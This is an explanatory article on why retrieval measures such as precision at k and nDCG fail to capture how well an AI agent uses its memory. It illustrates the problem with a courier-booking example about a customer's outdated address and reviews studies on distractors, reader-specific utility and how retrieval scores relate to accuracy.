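# Why precision at k and nDCG do not show whether an AI agent uses its memory well

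## What do precision at k and nDCG measure, and what is an agent's memory?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or placing orders, over many steps or sessions. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and on its own it carries nothing over between sessions. Developers therefore give agents a memory store, a set of records outside the model that the agent can look up later. A record might be a fact about a customer, a note on what went wrong last time, or part of an old conversation.

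Researchers often score these memories with measures from search-engine research. Precision at k is the share of the top k retrieved records that are relevant. nDCG at k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a relevant record less credit the lower it is in the list. Both measures score a list of records, but an agent's memory is meant to improve what the agent does, and that takes more than a good list.

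### How an agent's memory works

A shop might use an agent to book couriers. Over several months, the agent has stored three records about a customer named Dana: her old address, her new address and her preference for afternoon deliveries. Such records go through three stages: the agent writes them, retrieves them and uses them.

At the write stage, the agent or the software around it turns events into records. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) split this stage into formation and evolution. During formation, the system picks out whatever may be useful later from tool outputs, reasoning and feedback, instead of storing the whole history. During evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards records of little use. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) also treats this upkeep as part of writing, and adds that a single bad write can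 pollute the store for many steps afterwards. Dana's assistant has done no upkeep, so when she gave her new address, it saved a new record and left the old one unchanged.

Retrieval happens when there is a parcel to send. The system builds a query from the task and returns a short ranked list of records. A common method turns every record into a vector of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the records nearest to the query. Du notes that such stores grow easily to millions of records but lose the relations between them, so a search can show which records are most similar but not what caused what. Without extra mechanisms, a search also cannot show which record replaced another, because both of Dana's addresses are very similar to the question of where Dana lives. Some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and others keep retrieving as the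 task goes on.

Then the reader, meaning the language model that receives the retrieved records, takes them together with the task and answers or acts. Du writes this step as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $M_t$ is the memory store, $\mathcal{R}$ is retrieval, $g_t$ stands for the agent's current goals, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, usually just the language model, which produces the action $a_t$. Retrieval measures score the inner term, $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$. The action depends on that term and also on whatever $\pi_\theta$ does with it. The result of the action then goes back into the store, so mistakes can feed on themselves: if the assistant sends a parcel to the old house and files a note of the delivery, the store now holds one more record in favour of the wrong address.

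Du uses names from psychology for several kinds of records. Episodic records describe particular events, such as the message in which Dana said she had moved. Semantic records hold general knowledge without the events it came from, so "Dana prefers afternoons" may sum up a dozen requests. Procedural records hold reusable skills, such as a script for rebooking a failed delivery. Working memory is whatever is currently in the model's context. Hu and colleagues use slightly different categories, dividing memory into factual memory, experiential memory (what the agent has learned from carrying out tasks) and working memory.

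Dana's case is fairly typical of what benchmarks test. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that benchmarks for user-facing agents mostly treat memory as fetching facts about a user from long dialogues and using them later.

### Four measures and a case worked by hand

Each of the usual retrieval measures needs a query, a ranked list and a verdict on which records are relevant. Relevance here is a judgment that a record bears on the query, and whoever makes that judgment does so without watching what the reader does with the record. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the record at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if it is not, and let $n$ be the number of relevant records in the whole store. Then

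$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i \qquad\qquad \text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i$$

Precision drops when irrelevant records get into the top k. Recall drops when relevant ones stay out of it.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first relevant record, so the records below it don't affect the score. A query scores $1/r$ if its first relevant record is at rank $r$, and MRR is the average over all queries. Kantor and Voorhees devised it for searches with exactly one right document, according to *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010). MRR is sensitive to small changes at the top of the list, where a drop from rank 1 to rank 2 halves that query's score.

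nDCG is the most elaborate of the four. It adds up relevance down the list, dividing each record's contribution by a logarithm that grows with rank, and then divides the total by the best total that any ranking could have reached:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{y_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

IDCG is the DCG of the ideal ranking, with all the relevant records at the top.

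Suppose a system returns three records. The records at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant, and the store holds no other relevant records, so $n = 2$. Precision at 3 is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall at 3 is 2/2 = 1, and the reciprocal rank is 1. For nDCG, rank 1 contributes $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ and rank 3 contributes $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$, so the DCG is 1.5. The ideal ranking puts the two relevant records at ranks 1 and 2, which gives a DCG of $1 + 1/\log_2 3 = 1.631$. So nDCG at 3 is 1.5/1.631 = 0.92.

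The 0.67 is the highest precision at 3 that any system could get on this query, because there are only two relevant records to find. Precision at k can't reach 1 when fewer than k relevant records exist.

The nDCG of 0.92 depends on the discount formula. The original definition divides the gain at rank $i$ by $\log_2 i$ and leaves rank 1 undiscounted. Rank 2 also keeps its full weight, because $\log_2 2 = 1$. With this formula, the same list has a DCG of 1.631 and an ideal DCG of 2, so its nDCG is 0.82.

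A bigger difference is which records count toward the ideal ranking. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents*, build it only from the relevant records that the system retrieved. If a system finds one of two relevant records and ranks it first, the usual formula gives 1/1.631 = 0.61, while theirs gives a perfect 1.0. They also report recall, which does reflect the missing record, but anyone comparing nDCG figures across papers should check which ideal ranking each paper uses.

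The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher. *Twists and Turns* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in exploration tasks, compares its own method with HippoRAG2 on the top 20 retrieved windows of dialogue. HippoRAG2 found more of the evidence, so it has the better recall (0.591 against 0.550), but the benchmark's own method put what it found nearer the top and has the better nDCG (0.354 against 0.323). Neither score shows which method would serve an agent better, since that depends on whether the agent needs all of the evidence or mainly needs the first few records to be good.

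### Where the measures come from

The method behind these measures goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's experiments on library indexing at Cranfield in England, around 1960. According to Sanderson, Cleverdon gathered 1,400 titles and abstracts for the second Cranfield collection from the reference lists of about 200 research papers. The papers' authors each wrote a question that summed up the problem their paper addressed, and rated how relevant each of their references was to the question. Students then checked every document against every question and showed the authors any that looked relevant but weren't in their reference lists.

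The product was a test collection: fixed sets of documents, queries and relevance judgments. A researcher can run any search system on it and compute a score without involving users. Voorhees (2002) explains in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that this gives experimenters control over what varies, and more statistical power for less money than studies with users. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees points to numerous techniques that were developed on test collections and later improved search systems in real use. Voorhees also stresses in the slides that the scores are for comparing systems on one collection, and that an absolute score means nothing by itself.

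nDCG came later. In 2002 Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, started from a person reading down a ranked list. Highly relevant documents are worth more to this person than marginal ones. And the further down a document stands, the less likely the person is ever to look at it, because time and effort run out and because the documents higher up may already have supplied what it contains. The logarithm stands for that fading attention. Its base is adjustable, with a larger base for a more patient reader. (Several assumptions in this picture fit badly when the reader is a language model that receives the whole list in one prompt.)

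Benchmarks for agent memory are built much like a Cranfield collection. Past conversations serve as the documents, questions about them serve as the queries, and annotators mark which passages hold the evidence for each answer. *MEMOIR* (2026), for example, describes a memory system and tests it on 1,905 question-and-answer pairs from ten long dialogues. Its primary measure is recall at 5, the fraction of the annotated supporting memories that appear among the top five retrieved items.

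Retrieval scores are useful because an agent's wrong answer may come from a bad search or from a bad reading of a good search, and the final answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Huang and colleagues say recall at k and nDCG are popular because they separate finding the right evidence from phrasing the answer well. *WorldMemArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, treats retrieval scores as the link between what the system stored and what it answered. Researchers usually report retrieval scores alongside other measures. *AgentMemBench* (2026), for example, reports recall at k, MRR and nDCG together with answer accuracy, faithfulness to the retrieved text, and cost.

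### Dana's parcel

A parcel for Dana comes in, and the assistant looks up where to send it. Retrieval returns the old address first, the new address second and the preference for afternoons third. Precision at k and nDCG are two ways to score that list.

The score depends on what counts as relevant. Someone who asks whether each record bears on Dana's address will say yes to both addresses and no to the afternoons. This is a normal standard. TREC, the evaluation exercise that has carried on the Cranfield method since 1992, instructed its assessors in its early years to mark a document relevant if any piece of it was, however small. By that standard, the two relevant records hold the top two places, which is the best possible ranking, so nDCG at 3 is 1.0 even though the parcel can still go to the old house.

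It would also be 1.0 with the new address on top. Swapping the two addresses does not change any of the four measures as long as both have the same label.

Better labels help. A stricter judge might mark only the new address as relevant. Or the judge might use grades, which is what Järvelin and Kekäläinen designed nDCG for, and give the new address a 3 and the old one a 1 (the grade then takes the place of $y_i$ in the formula). Here is the worked case from before, next to Dana's list under each way of labelling:

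| List | Precision at 3 | Recall at 3 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case: relevant records at ranks 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Dana, both addresses relevant | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dana, new address graded 3 and old address graded 1 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Dana, only the new address relevant | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The labels are partly at fault, since an evaluator who knows which address is current can relabel the records so that nDCG is lower when the old address is ranked first. But relabelling still doesn't show which address the reader uses. The reader might notice from the dates that Dana has moved and book the courier to the new house, or it might take the top record and book the courier to the old one. The list is the same in both cases, so every number in the table is the same too.

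Search researchers have long worried that a relevant document may not be useful. Sanderson describes how Cooper, an early critic of test collections, wanted to separate topical relevance from what Cooper called utility, and named a document's recency as one thing that might affect utility. Recency is the problem with Dana's address. A slide from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, makes the same distinction. The slide, *Relevance Judgments*, covers the main source of criticism of the Cranfield tradition and includes the point that "relevance does not entail utility".

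Du's survey of March 2026 makes the point most directly for agents. Precision at k and nDCG show whether the system retrieved the right document, but not whether the agent used it correctly or whether fetching it was worth the delay. (If the order form already has Dana's new address on it, even a flawless lookup only adds delay.) Du argues this in a few lines and runs no experiment, but the claim is clearly right about the definitions, since the formulas don't include the agent's action $a_t$. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. If agents nearly always used the relevant records they got well, a retrieval score would be an adequate stand-in for the quality of their decisions. Du still includes precision and recall of the retrieved records in a longer list of measures to report.

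Du also names four concerns that classical retrieval evaluation does not measure: staleness, contradiction, forgetting quality and governance compliance. Dana's three records illustrate all four. Her old address is stale because a new one has replaced it. It also contradicts the new one, and the assistant has to notice the conflict before it can resolve it. With good forgetting, the store would perhaps have dropped the old address when she moved and kept her preference for afternoons, which may be just as old but is still true. Governance covers privacy, access and requests for deletion. If Dana had asked the shop to erase her old address, returning it at rank 1 would breach that request, but nDCG at 3 would still be 1.0 if both addresses were labelled relevant.

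## Which assumptions of these metrics fail when a language model reads the results?

Järvelin and Kekäläinen designed nDCG for a person reading down a list, but an agent's records all reach a language model in one prompt. Four assumptions that are reasonable for the person are doubtful for the model, and the usual measures don't all make the same ones:

| Assumption | Precision and recall at k | MRR | nDCG |
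|---|---|---|---|
| Attention falls steadily with rank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-relevant records do no harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A record's value does not depend on the other records | Yes | No, only the first relevant record counts | Yes |
| Relevance is the same for every reader | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(Precision does drop when an irrelevant record takes a relevant one's place, but a blank record would lower it just as much.)

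Most of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages, often from Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The passages correspond to an agent's records.

### Attention falls steadily with rank

In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) moved a single relevant passage down a list of irrelevant ones and had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, answer from each version. The model was more accurate when the passage was at the start or end of the list than when it was in the middle, but nDCG kept falling as the passage moved down.

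Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, ran the same kind of experiment with the same model and lists of five. Here are their accuracy figures next to the scores that the formulas give:

| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| nDCG at 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
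| Precision at 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model was most accurate when the passage came last, right next to the question in the prompt, which is also where nDCG is lowest.

Still, the spread is under four points, and it nearly disappears with real search results. A real list has misleading passages near the top as well as relevant ones, and a favoured position increases the influence of both. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering the top five passages, including reverse order and orders fitted to the model's preferences, and none performed significantly differently from random shuffling. Replacing nDCG's discount with a U-shaped one would therefore gain little, and it makes more sense to drop the discount. Rank still affects which records get into the prompt, so it remains useful to a developer who hasn't settled on k.

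### Non-relevant records do no harm

A person can glance at a useless search result and move on. To find out how far a language model can do the same, Trappolini and colleagues used a score called the distracting effect, which Amiraz and colleagues had devised. The reader gets a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

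$$DE_q(p) = 1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They called a passage a weak distractor if this value was below 0.2 and a hard one if it was above 0.8. Then they gave six models one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. Accuracy was lower with the hard distractors than with the weak ones, by between 5.1 points (Gemma 4B) and 9.1 points (Qwen 7B). Llama 70B dropped from 90.3% to 83.5%, a bigger loss than the much smaller 3B version's. Precision, recall, MRR and nDCG are identical for both kinds of list.

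Hard distractors are also common. When Cuconasu and colleagues searched by vector similarity, over 60% of queries had at least one in the top ten results. Search systems with better precision returned more distracting passages, presumably because a system that is good at finding text similar to the query also finds similar text that doesn't answer it.

Dana's old address, from the courier example, is probably about as hard as a distractor gets. A reader that sees only that record has no reason to hold back, since the record does give an address for Dana. (Contamination at k, a measure made for outdated memory, flags lists that hold both addresses.)

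### A record's value does not depend on the others

Precision, recall and nDCG all add up credit record by record. Two copies of Dana's preference for afternoons would therefore count twice, although the second adds nothing. Some records are also useful only in combination with others. A note that Dana moved in March contains no address, but alongside the two addresses it may show which one is current.

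The harm from distractors also isn't proportional to their number. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one passage that held the answer and a varying mix of hard distractors and harmless text. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one question set, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% they would have caused if every distractor did equal damage.

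Gao and colleagues explain this by how a model divides its attention. The shares must sum to one, and a token's share grows exponentially with how well it matches what the model is looking for. With a proportion $p$ of the filler made up of hard distractors, the share left for the right passage is roughly

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the pull that the filler would have if all of it were harmless, $b$ is its pull if all of it were hard distractors, and $c$ is the pull of the rest of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B they measured $b$ at about 340 times $a$. At $p = 0.1$ the hard distractors already account for about 97% of the filler's pull, so $\alpha$ has done much of its falling and further distractors make less difference. Filtering has the same problem in reverse. Removing hard distractors from a heavily contaminated prompt helped no more than removing the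 same amount of random text, until hardly any hard distractors were left.

This is good evidence against simple addition, but the scale is much larger than in most agent memory. A 128,000-token prompt holds around a thousand of these passages, so the "first drop" is about a hundred distractors. An agent that retrieves five records may behave differently.

### Relevance is the same for every reader

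A standard test collection uses the same relevance labels whichever model reads the results. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made separate labels for four models. They counted a passage as useful to a model only if the model got the question wrong without it and right with it. On two of their question sets, only about half the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence counted as useful to a given model.

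Good evidence can fail this test either because the model can already answer the question without it or because the model can't use the passage. The first reason can't explain every failure, because on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the models answered only 25% to 36% of the questions without a passage. It should matter even less for an agent's memory, since a model can't answer a question such as where Dana lives without a record of it.

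Each model also did best with its own useful passages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of Natural Questions correctly with them and 70.5% with human-chosen ones. Some of that gap comes from the design, because Zhang and colleagues picked each model's passages by checking that the model answered correctly with them. Human-chosen passages usually came second, ahead of passages picked for a different model, so they are a decent default for a developer who expects to change models.

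### Labels made by the reader

One way to repair the measures is to keep the formulas and let the reader produce the labels. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method they call eRAG. For each document $d$ in the list, the reader $\mathcal{M}$ answers the query from that document alone. The quality of the answer becomes the document's label:

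$$\mathcal{G}_q[d] = \mathcal{E}\big(\mathcal{M}(q, \{d\}),\ y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $\mathcal{E}$ is the task's own metric, such as exact match. The labels then serve as the relevance labels for precision, nDCG or any other ranking measure.

To check the method, Salemi and Zamani computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between retrieval scores and the quality of the reader model's final answers. On Natural Questions with a keyword search, the correlation for nDCG was 0.18 with human labels and 0.51 with eRAG labels. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.40. The reader model was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and it read 50 documents at a time.

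The method accounts for differences between readers but does not solve the independence problem. It would give a label of zero to the note that Dana moved in March, because that note alone is not enough to address a parcel. The correlation also fell as Salemi and Zamani added documents, which they attribute to scoring documents separately even though the reader uses them together. The method gives a zero both to a document that leads the reader to a wrong answer and to one that leads it to no answer.

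### UDCG

Trappolini and colleagues wanted a measure in which a misleading passage counts against the list. They give each passage a utility between −1 and 1:

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\big(1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q,p)\big)$$

$R$ is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. So a relevant passage earns more the likelier the reader is to answer from it, and an irrelevant passage loses more for the same reason. Their measure, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), adds up the two kinds separately and weights them differently:

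$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U^{+} + \gamma\,U^{-}}{k}\right)$$

$U^{+}$ and $U^{-}$ are the sums of the positive and negative utilities in the list. $\gamma$ sets how heavily distraction counts, and a value of 1/3 worked well across models and datasets. The metric has no rank discount, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Two lists of five passages, each with its only relevant passage in first place, both have an nDCG of 1.0, but their UDCG can differ. If the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9 in both lists, the positive part of UDCG is 0.9/5 = 0.18. In the first list, the other four passages are weak distractors with a distracting effect of 0.1 each, so the negative part is −0.4/15 = −0.027, the sum is 0.153, and UDCG is $\sigma(0.153)$, or about 0.54. In the second list, they are hard distractors with an effect of 0.9 each, so the negative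 part is −3.6/15 = −0.24, the sum is −0.06, and UDCG is about 0.485.

The formula can score a list without the answer above one that contains it. Five weak distractors of 0.1 each and no relevant passage give $\sigma(-0.033)$, or about 0.492, while the list with the answer among hard distractors gets 0.485. This happens because, with $\gamma$ at 1/3, enough hard distractors can outweigh the only useful record. Yet the six models answered 76% to 84% of questions correctly from lists of the second kind, and a list without the answer can't support a correct answer.

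Despite such cases, UDCG does better than nDCG on average. Trappolini and colleagues built ten lists of five passages for each question and ranked them by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals to answer, then wrong answers. They compared this ranking with each measure's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). UDCG had a higher correlation than nDCG in all 30 combinations of five datasets and six models.

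How much higher is less clear. They report a gain of 36%, or 10 points, for a version of UDCG with trained weights for each position. But averaging their 30 published correlations gives 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, with or without the trained weights. That is indeed 10 points, but it is a gain of about 18%. Plain precision averages 0.58 and has a higher correlation than nDCG in every combination. eRAG manages only 0.18. In a separate test, Trappolini and colleagues used the labels to pick passages for the models, and eRAG's labels led to fewer correct answers than their own utilities did. They put that down partly to eRAG's blindness to distraction and partly to ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score they used to grade its answers. (Salemi and Zamani had used other scores.)

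Their results on Natural Questions also show where the improvement comes from. These are averages over the six models:

| Measure | What changes from the row above | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | | 0.52 |
| Precision | No rank discount | 0.55 |
| UDCG without the negative part | Utilities in place of yes-or-no labels | 0.58 |
| UDCG | A penalty for distractors | 0.61 |

Each change adds about 0.03. Computing utilities requires access to the model's output probabilities, but a team without that access can still get the first gain by reporting precision.

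The utilities helped more with preventing wrong answers than with producing right ones. When Trappolini and colleagues used them to pick the best five passages out of 25, correct answers rose by less than two points compared with picking by relevance labels. Wrong answers fell a lot (from 9.5% to 3.0% for Llama 70B), largely because the models declined to answer more often. This is a good trade-off for an agent that books couriers, because asking Dana for her address is much less trouble than sending the parcel to the wrong house.

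### Should a metric penalise distractors at all?

Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, agrees with removing the rank discount but opposes adding a penalty for distractors. Dallaire argues that strong recent models, with good prompts, can resist distractors, so a penalty built into the metric would go out of date as models improve. The proposed alternative, RA-nWG@K, measures how close the retrieved set comes to the best set of K passages available for that query.

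A judge grades every passage in a pool from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it clearly answers the query. A passage of grade 5 has weight 1, and grades 1 and 2 have weight 0. The weights in between depend on how rare the top grade is. With Dallaire's default settings they reduce to

$$w_4 = \min\!\left(0.5\,\frac{n_5}{n_4},\ 1\right) \qquad\qquad w_3 = \min\!\left(0.1\,\frac{n_5}{n_3},\ 0.25\right)$$

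where $n_g$ is the number of passages with grade $g$. (If the pool has no grade 5, fixed weights of 1 and 0.2 apply.) The score is the total weight of the retrieved set divided by the highest total that any K passages from the pool could reach.

Suppose a pool has one passage of grade 5, four of grade 4, five of grade 3 and ten that are worse. Then $w_4$ is 0.125 and $w_3$ is 0.02, and the weights of the best five passages total 1.5. A set with the grade 5 passage and four worthless ones scores 1/1.5 = 0.67. A set with all four grade 4 passages and one of grade 3 scores 0.52/1.5 = 0.35. Ranking the first set higher makes sense if the query needs one decisive record, as an address lookup does.

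For less robust models, Dallaire suggests separately reporting Harm@K, the share of the top K passages with grade 1 or 2. Like older metrics, it wrongly treats all bad passages alike, so a set of five with four bad passages scores 0.8 whether those four are random passages or hard distractors.

Dallaire presents the idea that strong models resist distractors as a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future work. Later results are mixed. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, adding 20 distracting rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only slightly, from 99.7% to 98.8%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.9% to 76.6%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also uses logic problems. Most of the open-weight models it tested were stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some had perfect accuracy with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64. An irrelevant rule in a logic problem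 is a milder test than a record that offers a plausible wrong answer.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used harsher distractors, which a language model wrote to fit each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean score over eleven datasets fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The harmonic mean gives low scores extra weight, but the ordinary average also fell, from 80 to 57. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 33% on one set of questions that require several documents, but hardly changed on another set of search questions. Lee and colleagues also gave reasoning models tools such as retrievers and calculators. The tools helped when inputs were clean, but with distractors the tool-using agents did worse than the same models without tools. One explanation they offer is that agents trust tool outputs too readily and carry an early mistake into later steps.

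So the hypothesis may hold for some models on some tasks, but it isn't a safe default for agents. Dallaire's worry about ageing also applies less to UDCG than to a fixed penalty. UDCG measures each passage's distracting effect using the reader itself, so the penalty shrinks if a newer reader declines to answer from bad passages. But the reader sees each passage alone. A strong model might accept Dana's old address on its own and still reject it when the newer record is there too, in which case UDCG would overstate the harm.

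### What a repaired score leaves out

Retrieval scores may not predict answer quality even when passages are labeled more carefully. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) labeled passages by whether they contain evidence that helps answer the question, which is a stricter test than relevance. Human annotators confirmed that filtering by this label preferentially kept useful evidence, but retrieval scores based on it did not reliably predict answer quality on new topics. The measured effect of filtering on the answers also depended on the judge, with an improvement in a Qwen model's ratings and essentially none in Claude's ratings of the same answers.

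Even a measure that predicted answers well on average could miss what happens to one parcel. Suppose Dana's assistant would answer with probability 0.95 if given either address alone, and would never answer if given only the preference for afternoons. If only the new address counts as relevant, UDCG for the three records is 0.55 in any order. If a careless annotator marks both addresses relevant, the score rises to 0.65, because the old address now gets credit for how likely the assistant is to answer from it.

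Neither number depends on where the parcel goes, because UDCG's inputs come from trials that test one record at a time, before the assistant books anything. To find out how the new address affected this booking, someone would have to compare the assistant's choice with and without that record. Decision utility is based on this comparison.

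## Do better retrieval scores predict better agents?

Developers work on retrieval because they expect better retrieval to help the agent do better. Search researchers long made the same assumption about people, and around 2000 some began to test it.

### Human searchers

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for a ranking formula that scored well. On 14 topics from earlier TREC exercises, the Okapi formula raised average precision by 81% over a standard baseline. (Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, counting zero for each relevant document missed.) Then 24 librarians and graduate students searched on six new topics, three with each system. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. The documents they saved covered 33% of the known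 answers with the baseline and 39% with Okapi. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the sugar topic.

This is weaker evidence against retrieval scores than it seems. On the six new topics, Okapi's average precision was only 17.6% higher than the baseline's, and searchers did 18.2% better with it. The score predicted the average gain about right, but six topics were too few to distinguish that gain from chance. The score seems to have predicted results on single topics less well. On a topic about declining birth rates, Okapi had four times the baseline's average precision, but people did no better with it.

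In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) gave people search engines with mean average precision (MAP) set at levels between 55% and 95%. MAP had no significant relationship with how long people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with how many relevant documents they found in five minutes.

This is partly because MAP rewards finding every relevant document, while the first task needed just one. Scholer and Turpin's follow-up, *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, varied only the first result and kept the relevance of the other nine the same. The median times, reported in Scholer's *The Psychophysics of Search* (2012), were about 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant and 71 when it was highly relevant. So a score that fits the task can predict how well people do it.

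People also make up for bad results. *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment by Smith and Kantor with a degraded search engine that left out the first 299 results. Its users issued more queries and were about as successful as everyone else. In the paper's own study, 296 people compared pairs of result lists side by side and tended to prefer the list with the better score. An agent that retrieves only once can't compensate by searching again, so its performance should depend on retrieval more than a person's does.

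### The evidence for retrieval scores

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested nine memory systems on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten long conversations. Each system paired one of three ways of writing memory with one of three ways of retrieving it. The systems stored raw chunks of conversation, facts extracted by a language model, or summaries of whole sessions. They searched by keyword, by vector similarity, or by a hybrid method in which a language model picked the best five records from both sets of results. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in every case.

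A language model then judged which retrieved records were relevant and sorted the wrong answers. It was to call an error a retrieval failure if the system had not surfaced enough information, and a utilisation failure if at least one relevant record was there and the answer was still wrong. The last column below follows from their other figures, all of which are percentages:

| Store | Search | Precision at 5 | Accuracy | Retrieval failures | Utilisation failures | Utilisation failures as a share of errors |
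|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Keyword | 14.8 | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Raw chunks | Vector | 25.5 | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 | 24 |
| Raw chunks | Hybrid | 29.4 | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 33 |
| Extracted facts | Keyword | 10.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Extracted facts | Vector | 21.2 | 72.2 | 21.2 | 5.9 | 21 |
| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 27.7 | 77.3 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 30 |
| Summaries | Keyword | 17.1 | 62.7 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 17 |
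| Summaries | Vector | 21.8 | 70.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 27 |
| Summaries | Hybrid | 22.3 | 73.3 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 27 |

Across the nine systems, precision at 5 and accuracy correlate at 0.98. Accuracy averaged 57.1% with keyword search and 77.2% with the hybrid, while the best and worst ways of writing memory differed by only about 6 points on average. Utilisation failures stayed between 4% and 8% of all questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model uses relevant records well when it gets them, and that better retrieval would help more than cleverer ways of writing memory.

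Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that search many times before answering. They gave six open-weight models the same search tool, the same collection of about 100,000 documents and 830 hard questions. Human annotators had marked the "gold" documents, which contain enough to work out the answer. Liu and Zhu classed an error as a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document, and as a utilisation gap if it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with recall over the first 25 searches.

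Six agents are very few for a correlation, but Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. This is the best evidence for retrieval measures, because the difficulty of the question can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may still reflect the models' general ability, since a stronger model may be better at both searching and reading. When Liu and Zhu controlled for recall, the stronger agents' lead over the weakest one shrank by 56% to 60%, so recall accounts for a little over half of that lead.

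The division between retrieval gaps and utilisation gaps is rough. In 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilisation gaps, the agent had found only some of the gold documents, so incomplete retrieval may have caused those errors. By contrast, retrieval gaps fall to 24% of Kimi K2.6's errors when runs that ended before the agent gave an answer are excluded.

### Why the correlation is so high

Let $h$ be the share of questions for which the system retrieves the evidence it needs. Let $u$ be the share of those questions that it answers correctly, and $g$ the share it answers correctly when the evidence is missing. Then

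$$\text{accuracy} = h\,u + (1-h)\,g$$

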